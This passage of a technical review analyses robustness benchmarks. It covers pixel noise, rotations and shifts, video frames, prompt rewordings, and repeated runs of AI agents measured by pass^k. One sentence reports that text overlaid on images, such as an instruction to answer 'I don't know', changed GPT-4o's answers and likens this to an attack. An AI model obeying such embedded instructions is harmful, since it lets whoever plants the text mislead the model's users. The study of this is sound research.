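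The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. TRADES and CLP train on the clean image and add a penalty if an attack changes the network's output. MART and ALP use a similar penalty but train on the attacked image. In KL-PGD, a variant that Zhang and colleagues devised, the attack is designed to change the network's output probabilities as much as possible instead of raising the usual loss. The third and fourth columns cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

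| Training | Clean accuracy | ProbAcc(0.01), radius 0.03 | Correct under noise, radius 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 47.07% | 0.00% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 70.48% | 0.00% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 92.56% | 68.27% | 0.00% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 98.24% | 95.46% | 44.01% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 98.01% | 94.85% | 46.34% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 98.22% | 94.55% | 48.99% |
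| MART | 82.26% | 98.04% | 93.93% | 46.94% |
| ALP | 73.98% | 97.85% | 93.24% | 48.41% |
| CLP | 81.47% | 97.88% | 94.54% | 49.05% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 98.14% | 94.72% | 44.77% |

All seven methods that use attacks score higher than the other three in both noise columns. The order of the seven means little, because their quantile accuracies lie within 0.4 points of each other and a score of 98% on about 8,400 images has a standard error of 0.15 points.

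### Counting the images a network gets wrong

Zhang and colleagues exclude misclassified images. They argue that a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer under noise is "robustly wrong", and that this is not meaningful robustness. They found that Robey and colleagues' code includes these images, and regarded this as a possible inconsistency.

That is a good reason to give such an image no credit, but not to leave it out. Robey and colleagues compare each answer with the correct label, so a robustly wrong image already counts as a failure. Their PGD-trained network had a quantile accuracy of 83.18% at ρ = 0.1, just below its clean accuracy of 84.38%. If robustly wrong images had counted as successes, the score would have been close to 99%. Zhang and colleagues also quote another paper's rule that a misclassified image should have a robustness of 0, and applying that rule requires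 keeping the image in the average.

Excluding these images separates the effect of noise from ordinary errors, but each network is then scored on a different set of images. A network that misclassifies many difficult images is scored on an easier set. The PGD network's score covers 8,383 images and the uniform-noise network's covers 9,417.

Multiplying each score by clean accuracy counts the excluded images as failures. For PGD training, this gives 98.01% × 83.83% = 82.2%. The next table applies this calculation to the published figures.

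| Training | ProbAcc(0.01), radius 0.03 | Noise, 0.03 | Noise, 0.08 | Noise, 0.1 | Noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.2% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 89.4% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 83.2% | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| AT-PR | 84.8% | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.4% |
| PGD | 82.2% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 85.9% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

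At radius 0.03, the order reverses. Out of 1,000 noisy photographs, the PGD network classifies about 835 correctly, the uniform-noise network 933, and even the ordinary network 926. PGD training overtakes uniform-noise training between radius 0.08 and 0.1, and at 0.12 it leads by 13 percentage points. Adversarial training therefore helps most when the noise is much stronger in use than in training.

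### Other noise and other datasets

Part of that 13-point lead comes from the choice of training noise. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on Gaussian noise with the same nominal radius of 8/255. By the same calculation, that network classifies 89.8% of all images correctly under uniform noise of radius 0.08, compared with 82.1% for PGD training. At radius 0.12, the two are nearly equal, at 79.6% and 79.5%. Under Gaussian test noise of radius 0.12, PGD training does better, with 76.7% against 65.8%.

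Different types of noise with the same radius can differ in strength. The ordinary network scores 61.88% under Gaussian noise of radius 0.08 and 61.65% under uniform noise of radius 0.1, so the Gaussian noise is about as damaging as uniform noise with a 25% larger radius. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the radius, clipped at that radius, would have about this effect.

The results also vary a lot between datasets. The table shows the share of all images that each network classifies correctly under uniform noise of radius 0.12, again calculated from PRBench's figures. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but more varied images. Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-50 are subsets of ImageNet, and ViT-Large is a vision transformer with 307 million parameters.

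| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Uniform noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10, ResNet-18 | 1.1% | 18.0% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 16.9% | 30.4% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Large | 86.7% | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 92.9% | 88.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 45.7% | 48.7% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet-50, ResNet-18 | 69.9% | 70.3% | 58.8% |

PGD training is far ahead on CINIC-10 and CIFAR-100. In the other four rows, uniform-noise training leads even at the largest radius. On ImageNet-50, the PGD-trained network scores 11 points below the ordinary one. ImageNet-50 images are 224 pixels wide instead of 32, and independent noise in each pixel may largely cancel when a network combines information from so many pixels. Whatever the cause, results from 32-by-32-pixel images may not hold for photographs of ordinary size.

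### The CVaR network under stronger attacks

The CVaR network seems to lie between the extremes when PGD is the only attack. It withstands 20 steps of PGD on 33.45% of images, compared with 0.05% for the uniform-noise network. But the CVaR network's accuracy is 0.0% under both AutoAttack and the C&W attack (Carlini and Wagner, 2017).

Zhang and colleagues don't test why, but their figures suggest that the PGD attack failed. Both PGD and C&W follow gradients, and both took 20 steps here. The main difference is that C&W uses the gap between the network's class scores instead of cross-entropy, which avoids the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein found in other models. PGD had also not finished its search, since going from 10 to 20 steps lowered the CVaR network's accuracy by 8.3 points but the PGD-trained network's by only 1.4. A VGG-19 network trained on CVaR also has much higher accuracy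 under PGD (34.88%) than under C&W (0.02%).

This CVaR network is also quite unlike the one that Robey and colleagues trained, which had a clean accuracy of 93.82% and withstood PGD on only 0.71% of images. Both teams used 20 random draws per image, but a stricter tolerance ρ in PRBench could explain the difference, because Robey and colleagues found that lowering ρ reduces clean accuracy and raises accuracy under PGD. PRBench's low score for CVaR training may therefore reflect the benchmark's settings as much as the method.

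### Generalization gaps

The generalization gap is a network's score on its training images minus its score on test images. For noise of radius 0.03, Zhang and colleagues report a gap of 11.40 points for PGD training, 6.24 for ordinary training, 4.83 for uniform noise and 3.90 for CVaR.

PRBench must compute these gaps over all images, including misclassified ones, although it computes its robustness scores only over correctly classified images. The PGD network is right on 99.63% of noisy copies of the test images it classifies correctly, so a gap of 11.40 points would put its training score above 100%. Over all images, it scores about 94.9% on training images and 83.5% on test images, while the uniform-noise network scores 98.2% and 93.3%.

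A small gap isn't an advantage if both scores are low. Under PGD attack, the gap is 25.02 points for the PGD network and 0.04 points for the uniform-noise network. The second gap is small only because the uniform-noise network fails on nearly every image in both sets.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation. When a network's weights change slightly, an attack may settle on a different perturbation, which makes the training gradient jump. Their bound on the gap for adversarial training includes a term for these jumps, which don't occur with the average loss over noise. CVaR's gradient can also jump, although they claim that CVaR is as smooth as the average loss. For a model with one weight θ, noise δ uniform between −1 and 1, and a loss of 1 + θδ, the CVaR is 1 + (1 − ρ)|θ|. Its gradient jumps at θ = 0 for every ρ below 1, even though the loss is smooth.

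### What the "free" robustness costs

One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data with a ResNet-18 took 3 seconds with ordinary or uniform-noise training and 22 to 36 seconds with the six standard adversarial methods. CVaR training took 61 seconds and AT-PR took 160, even though Zhang and colleagues cut AT-PR's candidate perturbations per image from the original ten to five. These times contradict Robey and colleagues' claim, repeated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), that CVaR training takes much less computation than adversarial training.

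In a case study, Zhang and colleagues made adversarial training somewhat faster by adding a data-filtering step to TRADES. This cut the time per pass from 25 to 16 seconds and the gap under noise from 9.62 to 4.57 points, while accuracy under PGD fell by less than a point.

Therefore, only a developer who needs adversarial training anyway gets probabilistic robustness without extra computation or loss of accuracy. For someone who cares only about noise, PGD training takes ten times the computation and lowers clean accuracy by about ten points.

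### Are separate methods needed?

Zhang and colleagues propose the "bold hypothesis" that there may be limited practical need for separate training methods for probabilistic robustness. They add that such methods are not obsolete and that the hypothesis rests on their current evaluation. They would rather see work on adversarial training methods that serve both adversarial and probabilistic robustness, such as KL-PGD and AT-PR.

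They support this with a composite score in which adversarial methods rank highest. The score rescales each of seven metrics by its lowest and highest values, then weights them equally. For the ResNet-18 above, five points of quantile accuracy at ρ = 0.05 would count as much as 21 points of clean accuracy.

AT-PR was the best candidate for an exception. Zhao, who first proposed it, expected it to improve both adversarial and probabilistic robustness, and Zhang and colleagues reported that it improved probabilistic robustness more than standard adversarial training did. In PRBench, AT-PR has lower accuracy than PGD training under AutoAttack and about the same generalization gap. AT-PR correctly classifies 2.6 to 2.9 percentage points more of all noisy images than PGD training, mainly because its clean accuracy is higher. But KL-PGD does slightly better than AT-PR in a sixth of the time. When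 Zhang and colleagues reran AT-PR on the same dataset and architecture in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, its advantage in clean accuracy disappeared, and it scored 95.25% at noise scale 0.1, against 95.26% for PGD training.

The new method in that 2026 paper has a better case. Its scores are far above the networks' clean accuracies, so they must also exclude misclassified images. When the scores are multiplied by clean accuracy, the method still leads the best competing method in all four settings at noise scale 0.2, by 0.9 to 2.6 points. At scale 0.1, however, CLP overtakes it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, by 79.4% to 78.8%. If repeated runs confirm these results, a specialized method can improve on adversarial training under strong noise.

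A fair comparison would count every test image and match the training noise to the test noise in radius and type. The radius matters because scores fall steeply as it grows. In slides by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 scores 96.75% under learned noise of radius 4/255 but 52.49% under the same kind at 32/255. An adversarially trained network should also get a larger training radius when the test noise is larger, but neither PRBench nor the 2026 paper did this.

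The five-run CIFAR-10 experiment in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* comes closer to these conditions, since it counted all test images and included networks trained on the test noise. Noise training beat PGD training by about four points at both noise levels, but PGD training used a radius of 8/255 both times, so only the comparison at the weaker noise level is fully matched.

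## Taking the worst of several random transformations

Pixel noise has thousands of dimensions, so random draws almost never come near the worst perturbation. A small rotation combined with a shift has only three dimensions: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. A tester can therefore get fairly close to the true worst case by drawing k random transformations and keeping the most damaging one. Another option is to try a grid of transformations.

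### Ten guesses and 200 gradient steps

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size. That is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 24 pixels for ImageNet. They tested each image with one random transformation, with the worst of ten random transformations, with a gradient attack and with a grid of 775 transformations (every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts). The gradient attack works like PGD, but its 200 steps change the angle and the shifts instead of the pixels. An image passes the grid test only if the network classifies it correctly under all 775 transformations.

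In the table, the "augmented" networks trained on one random transformation of each image at a time. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Dataset and training | Clean | One random | Worst of ten | Gradient attack | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31 | 94.23 | 73.32 | 79.84 | 26.02 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62 | 60.93 | 20.13 | 62.69 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.02 | 90.92 | 79.92 | 85.92 | 58.90 |
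| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96 | 63.39 | 47.83 | 63.12 | 31.42 |
| ImageNet, augmented | 65.96 | 68.60 | 50.62 | 66.05 | 32.90 |

A single random transformation lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 32 points, whereas uniform noise within 8/255 lowered that of Robey and colleagues' network by only three. Lost image content explains little of the larger drop. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that no part of the image could move out of the frame, but a network trained on the bordered images still had a grid accuracy of only 6.55% on CIFAR-10.

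The gradient attack did surprisingly badly. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, its 200 steps did about as well as one random guess and far worse than ten. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many low peaks, and large flat areas for MNIST. A gradient attack climbs the nearest peak and stops. In pixel space, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD reached almost the same loss from any starting point.

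The small number of dimensions seems to be the obstacle, because an attack that can move in only three directions can rarely get around a dip in the loss. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) offers some support for this. When an attack could slightly displace individual pixels as well as transform the whole image, the loss surface in the paper's plots became much smoother.

Other kinds of search can also find less damaging transformations than random sampling does. In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, Barbany Mayor (2020) tried an evolutionary search on MNIST. This search repeatedly makes random changes to the most damaging transformation found so far. After 100 tries, the ordinary network still classified 38% of the digits correctly. Taking the worst of ten independent random draws lowered its accuracy to 27%, and grid search lowered it to zero.

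### Why a few hundred tries are nearly enough

Cutting the range of each of the three parameters in half gives eight boxes. A random transformation has a 1/8 chance of landing in the same box as the most damaging one, and at least one of ten does so with probability 74%. Halving the ranges of 3,072 colour values gives about 10^925 boxes, and even a million random draws have practically no chance of landing in the box that contains the most damaging change. A draw from the right box may still not cause an error, but with three parameters the tester can make the boxes small enough that it almost certainly will.

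In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) used the same 775-point grid and checked whether it was fine enough. Increasing the grid to 7,500 points lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained on the worst of ten transformations only from 70.35% to 68.28%. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, accuracy fell from 89.75% to 89.29%. The 775-point grid therefore found more than nine tenths of the errors that the larger grid found.

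This advantage disappears quickly as the number of parameters grows. Barbany Mayor added shearing and separate scaling of width and height, for six parameters in total. Five values for each of the three new parameters would increase the grid from 775 points to 96,875. A network trained on the worst of ten such transformations classified 75.91% of digits correctly under ten random tries, but 39.58% under 100. With three parameters, a network trained the same way reached 87.16% on the full grid. Some of the difference comes from harsher transformations, since the larger set lets a digit shrink to 60% of its size. However, the drop between 10 and 100 tries shows that ten were far from enough.

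### What the curve over k reveals

Accuracy under worst-of-k is the average of (1 − p(x))^k over images, where p(x) is the probability that the network fails on a random transformation of image x. If this probability were the same for every image, accuracy would fall geometrically with k. The ordinary ImageNet network is correct on 63.39% of random transformations, so it would be correct on all ten for only 1% of images. The measured figure is 47.83%, so its failures are concentrated on certain images. Engstrom and colleagues found the same concentration when they counted the failing grid points for each image. Most images had few, but about 10% of the correctly classified MNIST digits failed on at least a fifth of the grid.

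With a model of how p(x) varies, one can try to predict the rest of the curve. A simple choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. If 1 − p(x) follows it, then

accuracy at k = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

The measured accuracies at k = 1 and k = 10 determine a and b, and the formula then predicts the accuracy after 775 random tries. The next table applies this to the five networks above.

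| Network | Worst of ten if all images had the same p | Worst of ten, measured | 775 tries, predicted | Grid, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 55% | 73% | 30% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.7% | 20% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 39% | 80% | 62% | 59% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 1.0% | 48% | 29% | 31% |
| ImageNet, augmented | 2.3% | 51% | 29% | 33% |

The predictions are within about four points of the measured grid accuracy. This is closer than one might expect, because the grid points, unlike random draws, are evenly spaced and include the extreme corners of the set. For large k, the predicted accuracy falls in proportion to k^(−b), where the fitted b differs between networks. With ten times as many tries, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network (b = 0.62) misclassifies about three quarters of the images it had still classified correctly, while the ordinary ImageNet network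 (b = 0.11) misclassifies less than a quarter.

Extrapolating much further would be risky. The beta curve eventually falls to zero because the model gives practically every image some chance of failure, but the small loss on Yang and colleagues' finer grid suggests that real curves level off. A curve measured up to some k also contains very little information about images with failure probabilities far below 1/k. If 20% of images had p(x) = 0.001 instead of 0, the error rate would rise by only 0.2 points at k = 10, but by 12.6 points at k = 1,000. Predicting the error rate at k = 1,000 from measurements up to k = 10 therefore requires an assumption about very small failure probabilities.

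Fitting such a curve requires independent draws from one fixed distribution and the same images at every k. One set of n draws per image is enough for the whole curve up to k = n. If m of the n draws for an image are errors, the chance that k draws picked at random from the n are all correct is C(n − m, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging this chance over the images gives the curve's value at k.

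### Training on the worst of ten

Because gradient attacks worked so poorly, Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations of each training image and trained networks on the one with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as ordinary training. They also tried majority voting at test time, in which the network classifies several randomly transformed copies of the submitted image and returns the most common answer. Voting corrects an error when the network misclassifies fewer than half of the transformations around the submitted image. The table shows grid accuracy with and without voting. "Wider ranges" means that training used rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 13%.

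| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, voting | ImageNet | ImageNet, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.80% | 7.85% | 31.42% | 40.21% |
| One random transformation | 58.90% | 69.65% | 32.90% | 44.46% |
| Worst of ten | 69.17% | 77.33% | 52.76% | 56.45% |
| Worst of ten, wider ranges | 71.15% | 81.52% | 50.23% | 56.23% |

The best combinations raised grid accuracy from 26% to 98% on MNIST, from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet. On MNIST, training on single random transformations had already reached 96%. Voting lowers clean accuracy when the network is bad at rotated images. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell from 92.62% to 80.37%.

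Worst-of-ten training also improved average-case accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under one random transformation was 92.35%, compared with 90.92% for the augmented network. On ImageNet, it was 73.19%, compared with 68.60%. The ImageNet comparison may overstate the benefit, because something may have gone wrong in training the augmented network. Its clean accuracy was ten points below that of the worst-of-ten network, even though both learned almost entirely from transformed images. The CIFAR-10 result is more reliable, because Yang and colleagues obtained a similar one over five runs, with grid accuracies of 58.29% for training on random transformations and 71.17% for training on the worst of ten.

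Yang and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss, proportional to the difference between the network's outputs for the original image and the transformed one. This raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.17% to 77.47%. Even with a single random transformation per image, the penalty gave about 73%, more than training on the worst of ten without it. They chose the penalty's strength by grid accuracy on the test images, which slightly favours their method, but a wide range of strengths worked well. Trying more transformations per image helped less and less. In one version of the method, grid accuracy was 73.40% with k = 1, 77.34% with k = 10 and 77.52% with k = 20, and going from 10 to 20 roughly tripled the training time.

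Gradient steps were useful for training, though they were a poor test. One network that Yang and colleagues trained with five gradient steps appeared 89.87% accurate when they tested it with the same attack, but was only 69.74% accurate when they tested it with the grid. Still, combining gradient training with the penalty gave the best CIFAR-10 result, 78.93%.

Training against worst-case transformations does not have to lower clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a classifier that minimizes the worst-case loss also minimizes the clean loss, provided that images fall into separate groups of transformed versions and the label does not depend on the transformation. Training with the penalty and the worst of ten random transformations raised clean accuracy from 95.48% to 96.13% on SVHN, where house numbers already appear at various angles, but lowered it from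 92.11% to 90.41% on CIFAR-10.

Training against pixel attacks is no substitute for training against rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues found that it raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 2.80% to 6.02% and lowered it on MNIST from 26.02% to 1.20%. Sun and colleagues found that stronger pixel training reduced resistance to rotations and shifts but increased resistance to attacks that displace pixels locally. But their rotation attack relied on gradients, so it may have missed many errors.

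### Frames from the same video

The tester still has to choose the angles and shifts in these experiments. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, avoided this by taking their variants from videos. They picked one frame from each of 3,139 videos and up to ten frames on either side of it, all within about 0.3 seconds. Four people reviewed the frames and removed those with a wrong label or a visible change, such as fast motion or blur. A classifier had to classify every remaining frame correctly, typically about 20 besides the original.

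The median accuracy of 45 classifiers was 16 points lower on the worst frame than on the original frame in one dataset, and 10 points lower in the other. The best classifier in the first dataset fell from 84.8% to 70.2%. Some drop is inevitable for any imperfect classifier, because it has more chances to fail. But if the best classifier's errors had been independent, with a 15.2% error rate on each frame, it would have got all 21 frames right in only 3% of videos, rather than 70.2%. Its errors therefore cluster strongly in certain videos, though neighbouring frames are too similar to be treated as independent.

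An earlier study by Gu and colleagues found a loss of only about 3% for frames up to 0.3 seconds away. Shankar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the measure. Gu and colleagues checked how often the answer was still right on frames exactly a given time away, so brief errors at different moments in different videos barely affected their score. Both numbers can be correct. The average suits a photo search that classifies one frame per video, while the worst frame matters more for a vehicle that brakes whenever a single frame shows an obstacle.

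Accuracy on the worst frame rose almost linearly with accuracy on the original frame, so the two measures rank most pairs of classifiers the same way. In one exception, two networks were both right on 68.8% of original frames, but one scored 53.2% on the worst frames and the other 48.4%, a gap only slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty. Training on noise or other corruptions did not noticeably reduce the drop in accuracy from original to worst frames. Training against pixel attacks improved worst-frame accuracy by only about three points over classifiers of similar ordinary accuracy.

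### Tests of newer models

Much larger models still react to small shifts. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), applying the same one-pixel change to every image fooled then-current networks about 30% of the time. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that a one-pixel shift could significantly change the internal representation of about 40% of test images in leading models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Their remedy reduced the share of images on which such a shift could fool the model to below 5%, but lowered accuracy by one point.

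Some transformations lower performance much more than others. In *What DINO saw* (2026), a system built on DINOv2 that labels the regions of an image scored 0.762 on upright images and 0.760 when the image was shifted with wrap-around, but 0.456 after a quarter turn. Changing the viewpoint in three dimensions can lower performance even more. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes a test set of 100,000 object images rendered from angles chosen to fool one particular network. The best of the other classifiers reached only 29.37% on it. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) presents a method that tries to undo such changes by searching for the version of an image that a large pretrained model scores as most typical.

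*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tests models that answer questions about images. It applies 27 changes to each image, including small shifts, crops, rotations of 30 degrees and overlaid text, and reports both the share of single changes that alter the answer and the share of images for which at least one change does. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, 7% of single changes altered the answer, and 36% of images were affected at least once. If every image had been equally sensitive, about 86% would have been affected. For GPT-4o, now several generations old, 8% of sideways shifts altered the answer, and 19% of images were affected by at least one of eight shifts, where equal sensitivity would give about 49%. Across all changes, GPT-4o's answer changed for 93% of images, almost entirely because of overlaid text such as an instruction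 to answer "I don't know", which is closer to an attack than to a camera movement.

Newer and larger models still have this problem. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran a similar test on Qwen3-VL-2B and found that 7.9% of single changes altered the answer, and that at least one change altered the answer for 37.6% of images. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) reports much higher rates on medical images, where rotating the detector altered 57.3% of answers for Qwen3-VL-8B and 63.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

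A transformation can correct a wrong answer as well as spoil a correct one. Wani and colleagues found that shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones, so average accuracy hardly moved. Rotations turned 390 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected 262. Instability may still help to predict errors on the original image. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were far more likely to be right on images where none of the changes altered the answer. They also used the stability of small open models to predict, with high precision, which questions much larger closed models would answer correctly.

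## Language models tested across rewordings and repeated runs

To perturb a language model, testers reword a request, change the layout of the prompt (the text that the model receives), or run the same prompt again. Repeating a prompt can change the result because a language model usually picks each word of its answer at random, according to probabilities it has computed. For all three perturbations, p(x) is the probability that the model fails on task x, and the measures from image testing also apply.

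### The worst of eleven wordings

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, took requests from a standard test of instruction following and used GPT-4 to write ten paraphrases of each. They checked the paraphrases by hand to make sure they kept the meaning and read naturally. A model's score on a wording is the estimated probability that its answer beats GPT-4 Turbo's, with GPT-4 Turbo also acting as judge. For each request, they took the average, lowest and highest score over the eleven wordings (the original and its ten paraphrases), then averaged each of these over all requests.

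| Model | Average wording | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 19.52% | 5.42% | 43.54% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 23.97% | 4.83% | 52.05% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 29.18% | 9.38% | 54.86% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 31.04% | 8.73% | 62.38% |

For the largest Llama model, the best and worst wordings are 45 points apart. Some of this gap would appear even if wording made no difference, because the lowest of eleven noisy scores is always below their average. Running a single wording eleven times would show how much of the gap comes from noise.

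The worst wording is also hard to predict. The Llama models all had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and neither a model's internal activations nor the probability it assigned to a wording predicted the model's score. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar result for models that grade other models' answers. It coded 50 grading prompts on six features, including length, syntax and choice of verb, and none of them predicted how well the graders agreed.

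These Llama and Gemma models are several generations old, as are the models behind an often-quoted gap of 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats, which *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites from earlier work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested five paraphrases per task on 15 newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Sensitivity to wording still varied substantially between models, though the latest ones generally showed modest improvements. The paper's score divides accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original, so it is an average-case measure and doesn't capture how low accuracy falls on the worst wording.

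### Quantiles over a hundred templates

A template is the fixed text around a question, such as the instruction and the answer-option labels. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) compute each template's accuracy over all questions, then take quantiles across templates. They interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert in writing prompts could achieve, and the 5% quantile as the low-end result for a user without that skill.

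Trying 100 templates on all of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, would take 1.4 million runs. Their method, PromptEval, tries each template on only a few questions. In its simplest form, it fits the model

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

where θ is the quality of the template and β the difficulty of the question. Results from other templates show how hard a question is, so the method can correct for a template that happened to get hard questions, and can predict the missing results. On MMLU, it estimated the quantiles accurately with as many runs as two ordinary evaluations. Extreme quantiles such as the lowest 5% generally needed more runs than the median.

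The formula assumes that a better template helps on every question. This is often good enough for estimating a template's average accuracy, but it can't identify the worst wording of each request, which is what Cao and colleagues measured. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with nine of ten templates, and the failures are spread evenly across the templates. Every template then has an accuracy of about 90%, as does every quantile across templates, but accuracy on the worst template for each question is 0%. A company that uses one fixed template in its product needs the 90% figure, while the 0% figure applies when a user can keep rewording a question until the model fails.

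The MMLU results suggest that such cancellation happens. Averaged over all subjects, the choice of template made relatively little difference, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best of 15 models with every template. But within a single subject, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart. Maia Polo and colleagues also varied the prompt of a model that graded four others, and the ranking of the four changed for 36% of the templates.

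### Eight successes in a row

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as changing a booking. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service requests, with another model playing the customer. A run succeeds if the agent leaves the shop's or airline's database in the one correct final state and gives the customer all the required information.

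τ-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If p(x) is the probability of failing task x in a single run, pass^k is the average of (1 − p(x))^k, which is accuracy under worst-of-k. The paper estimates it from repeated runs of each task, using the same formula as for random image transformations. In contrast, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming tasks, where automatic tests can pick out the working answer.

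Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs. If every task is equally hard and the runs are independent, its probability of succeeding at a task eight times in a row (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or 43%. If it always fails the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds at the rest, pass^8 is 90%.

In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of runs on the retail tasks, but its chance of succeeding at the same task in all eight runs (pass^8) was below 25%. That falls between the roughly 2% expected if all tasks were equally hard and the 61% expected if the same tasks failed every time.

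### Where current agents fail

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. The table covers six of the models. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of each model's failed runs that were on tasks it never solved.

| Model | Success per run | Solved 20 of 20 times | Never solved | Failures on never-solved tasks |
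|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 20.9% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 8.9% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 13.2% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 29.0% | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 6.1% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 22% |

If all tasks were equally hard, none of these models would have solved even 0.1% of them in all 20 runs. Their failures therefore cluster on certain tasks, but to very different degrees. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same success rate per run, but Astra is more than three times as likely to solve a task every time. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of tasks at least once, compared with 71% for Astra, so most of the tasks that Astra never solved are solvable.

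Each model would fail about 420 times in 1,000 runs on tasks like these. A company could identify most of the tasks Astra fails in advance by trying each task a few times, and assign those to its staff. With Kimi-K3, one successful trial is much weaker evidence that the next run will succeed, but retrying helps more if someone can check the result.

(The third column counts the tasks that a model solved in all 20 runs. Li and colleagues' own pass^20 instead raises each task's success rate to the 20th power, which gives 36% credit for 19 successes out of 20. By that method, Kimi-K3 scores 17.60%. Their figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, exactly matches the count, so their table seems to mix the two methods.)

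Other tests from 2026 also show partial clustering. In *E-Bench* (2026), Kimi-K3 succeeded in 73.79% of runs and solved 58.82% of tasks in all three attempts. That is about halfway between the 40% expected if all tasks were equally hard and the 74% expected if each task either always passed or always failed. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of visual software engineering, GPT-6 Astra solved 62.1% of the game tasks at least once in three attempts and 34.5% all three times. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 2% all three times. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time.

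How consistent a model is also depends on the task. *CausalDS* (2026) tests causal reasoning with data. Astra's success on its yes-or-no questions barely depended on the number of attempts, k. When Astra had to give an interval, the expected worst loss among k attempts rose steeply with k.

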